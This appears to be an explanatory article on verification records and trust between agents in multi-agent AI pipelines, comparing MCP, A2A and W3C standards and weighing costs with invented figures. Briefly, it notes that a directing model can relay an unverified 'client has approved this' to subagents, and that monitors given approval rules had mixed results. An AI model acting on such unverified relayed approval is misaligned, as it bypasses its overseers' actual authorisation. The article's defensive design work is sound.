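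Messages from the directing Claude to its subagents receive more trust than messages the other way, because it acts as their operator or user. If it tells a subagent that "the client has approved this", the subagent hears this from one of its own principals, although the client's approval is just as second-hand. Some of the constitution's general cautions could help. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should also be wary of giving more than user-level trust to text in a user's message that purports to come from the operator, but it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. According to the January text, Anthropic will probably provide more detailed guidance for multi-agent systems.

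This guidance shapes Claude's training but doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow it. Anthropic acknowledges on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Hu also had mixed results when giving monitors a similar rule in their instructions. Software that blocks an action until it finds a valid approval would be more dependable than a model instructed to ask for one.

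On its own, the rule also wastes good checks that were already done. A guess and a figure that the chief economist compared with the official table would both arrive as reports, and the ministry's official would again face 20 hours of checking. The second half of the rule also depends on some claims arriving with records, because otherwise nothing relayed could count as verified. The default and the record therefore work best together. A developer who can add only one should start with the default, because records are dangerous in a pipeline where a claim without one looks approved.

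### What agent protocols can carry today

The common standards for agents and provenance let developers add a verification record, but they have no standard field for whether anyone has checked a claim.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the labels on tools describe what a tool may do, not whether its results are right. A separate set of optional labels in the published schema gives the content's intended audience, importance and date of last change. The code library for the July 2026 version includes a warning to developers that a server's description of itself is "self-reported and unverified" and shouldn't affect behaviour or security. That warning is about the server's identity, and developers can't attach it to a claim about building permits.

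In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) listed five open proposals for new labels or related features. SEP-1913, written by people from GitHub and OpenAI, comes closest to a verification record. A November 2025 summary on the page for SEP-1862 lists labels for sensitive or private data, signs of malicious activity, and attribution. It also includes rules for keeping sensitivity labels attached as data moves between tools. Attribution would help with provenance, but none of the listed labels records whether anything has been checked. An interest group is considering whether labels should apply to tools' results as well as to the tools, but it can only make recommendations.

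A2A is no further along. Its first stable version dates from March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. A2A calls the finished product of a task an artifact. According to Google Cloud's documentation, an artifact has an identifier, a name, a description, its content, and optional fields for custom metadata and extensions. A2A also supports signed "agent cards", which describe an agent and how to reach it. Lin (2026) warns in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* against treating a card as permission to do anything. A signed card also isn't evidence that the agent's work is right.

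Two older standards come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV describes how people and programs produced an item and what they made it from. It could represent the chief economist's comparison as an activity that used the official table, but it has no standard terms for the result or scope of a check. Verifiable Credentials are signed statements, such as digital diplomas. They can include evidence, an expiry date and a way to look up whether the issuer has withdrawn them. Verifying a credential confirms that it is authentic and current, but not that its contents are true.

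| Standard | What it can record | What a verification record would still need |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audience, importance and date of content, plus custom fields | An agreed field for the check |
| A2A | A finished result, plus custom metadata and extensions | An extension that both agents support |
| W3C PROV | Who did what to an item, and its sources | Terms for the method, scope and result of a check |
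| Verifiable Credentials | A signed statement, its evidence, expiry and withdrawal | Shared terms for checks, and a link to the exact claim |

One internet draft would add signed messages and agent identities to MCP. The copy hosted by the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, has a section on "Provenance vs Safety". A signed message would show who had sent the permit figure, but it would still need a separate field to show whether anyone had verified the figure.

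Proposals for such a field come mostly from research papers, including Hu's and *The Civilization Framework*. Developers can try one without waiting for a standard, because MCP lets them add custom fields, and its maintainers recommend testing an idea that way before proposing it for everyone. Off-the-shelf clients will ignore a field they don't recognise, so the method suits a consultancy that controls both ends of its pipeline better than a consultancy and a ministry with separate software. A2A's extensions could connect the two, because according to Aion's documentation, an extension can require data in a particular format and agents can declare which extensions they support.

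### Where a record would repay its cost

Whether all this is worth doing depends on what happens when somebody acts on a wrong claim. Let e be the chance that a claim is wrong, a the chance that somebody acts on it, s the chance that a record leads somebody to catch the error first, and L the loss if nobody does. The record is worth its cost when

e × a × s × L > c,

where c is the average cost per claim of making the record and of any extra checks it prompts.

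The table compares two uses of the consultancy's agents. Its figures are invented, and it measures all losses in working time. One pipeline writes a daily digest of housing news for staff. The other prepares figures that the ministry will use to set a subsidy.

| | News digest | Subsidy figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is wrong (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that somebody acts on it (a) | 1% | 50% |
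| Chance that a record leads to a catch (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from acting on a wrong claim (L) | 2 hours | 400 hours |
| Expected saving per claim | about 2 seconds | 5 hours |
| Cost per claim (c) | 1 minute | 30 minutes |

Keeping a record for each claim in the digest isn't worth the cost. One line at the top saying that nobody has checked the contents would do nearly as well, as long as staff who want to reuse a figure go back to its source. For the subsidy figures, however, the expected saving is ten times the cost, so a record would still be worth keeping if the estimates were considerably too optimistic.

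The same claim can move from one pipeline to the other. If an analyst copies the permit figure from the digest into the subsidy calculation, the figure's chance of affecting a decision rises from 1% to 50%, but it has no record. The consultancy could save the link and the original note for every claim in the digest, which software can do easily, and require a full record only when somebody reuses the claim in more important work.

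Records also save more time when several readers rely on the same claim. If ten organisations would each spend half an hour checking the permit figure, one check that they all accept saves four and a half hours. But a mistake in that check could mislead all ten. The ministry has the most to lose, so it should still open the official table before setting the subsidy, even if the other nine rely on the record.

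Some actions are too serious to authorize from a stored record alone. Before an agent deletes a production database or makes a large payment, the software should check with the approval system that the permission exists and is still valid. The record can still help with this check by supplying the approval's identifier and the exact action that somebody approved.
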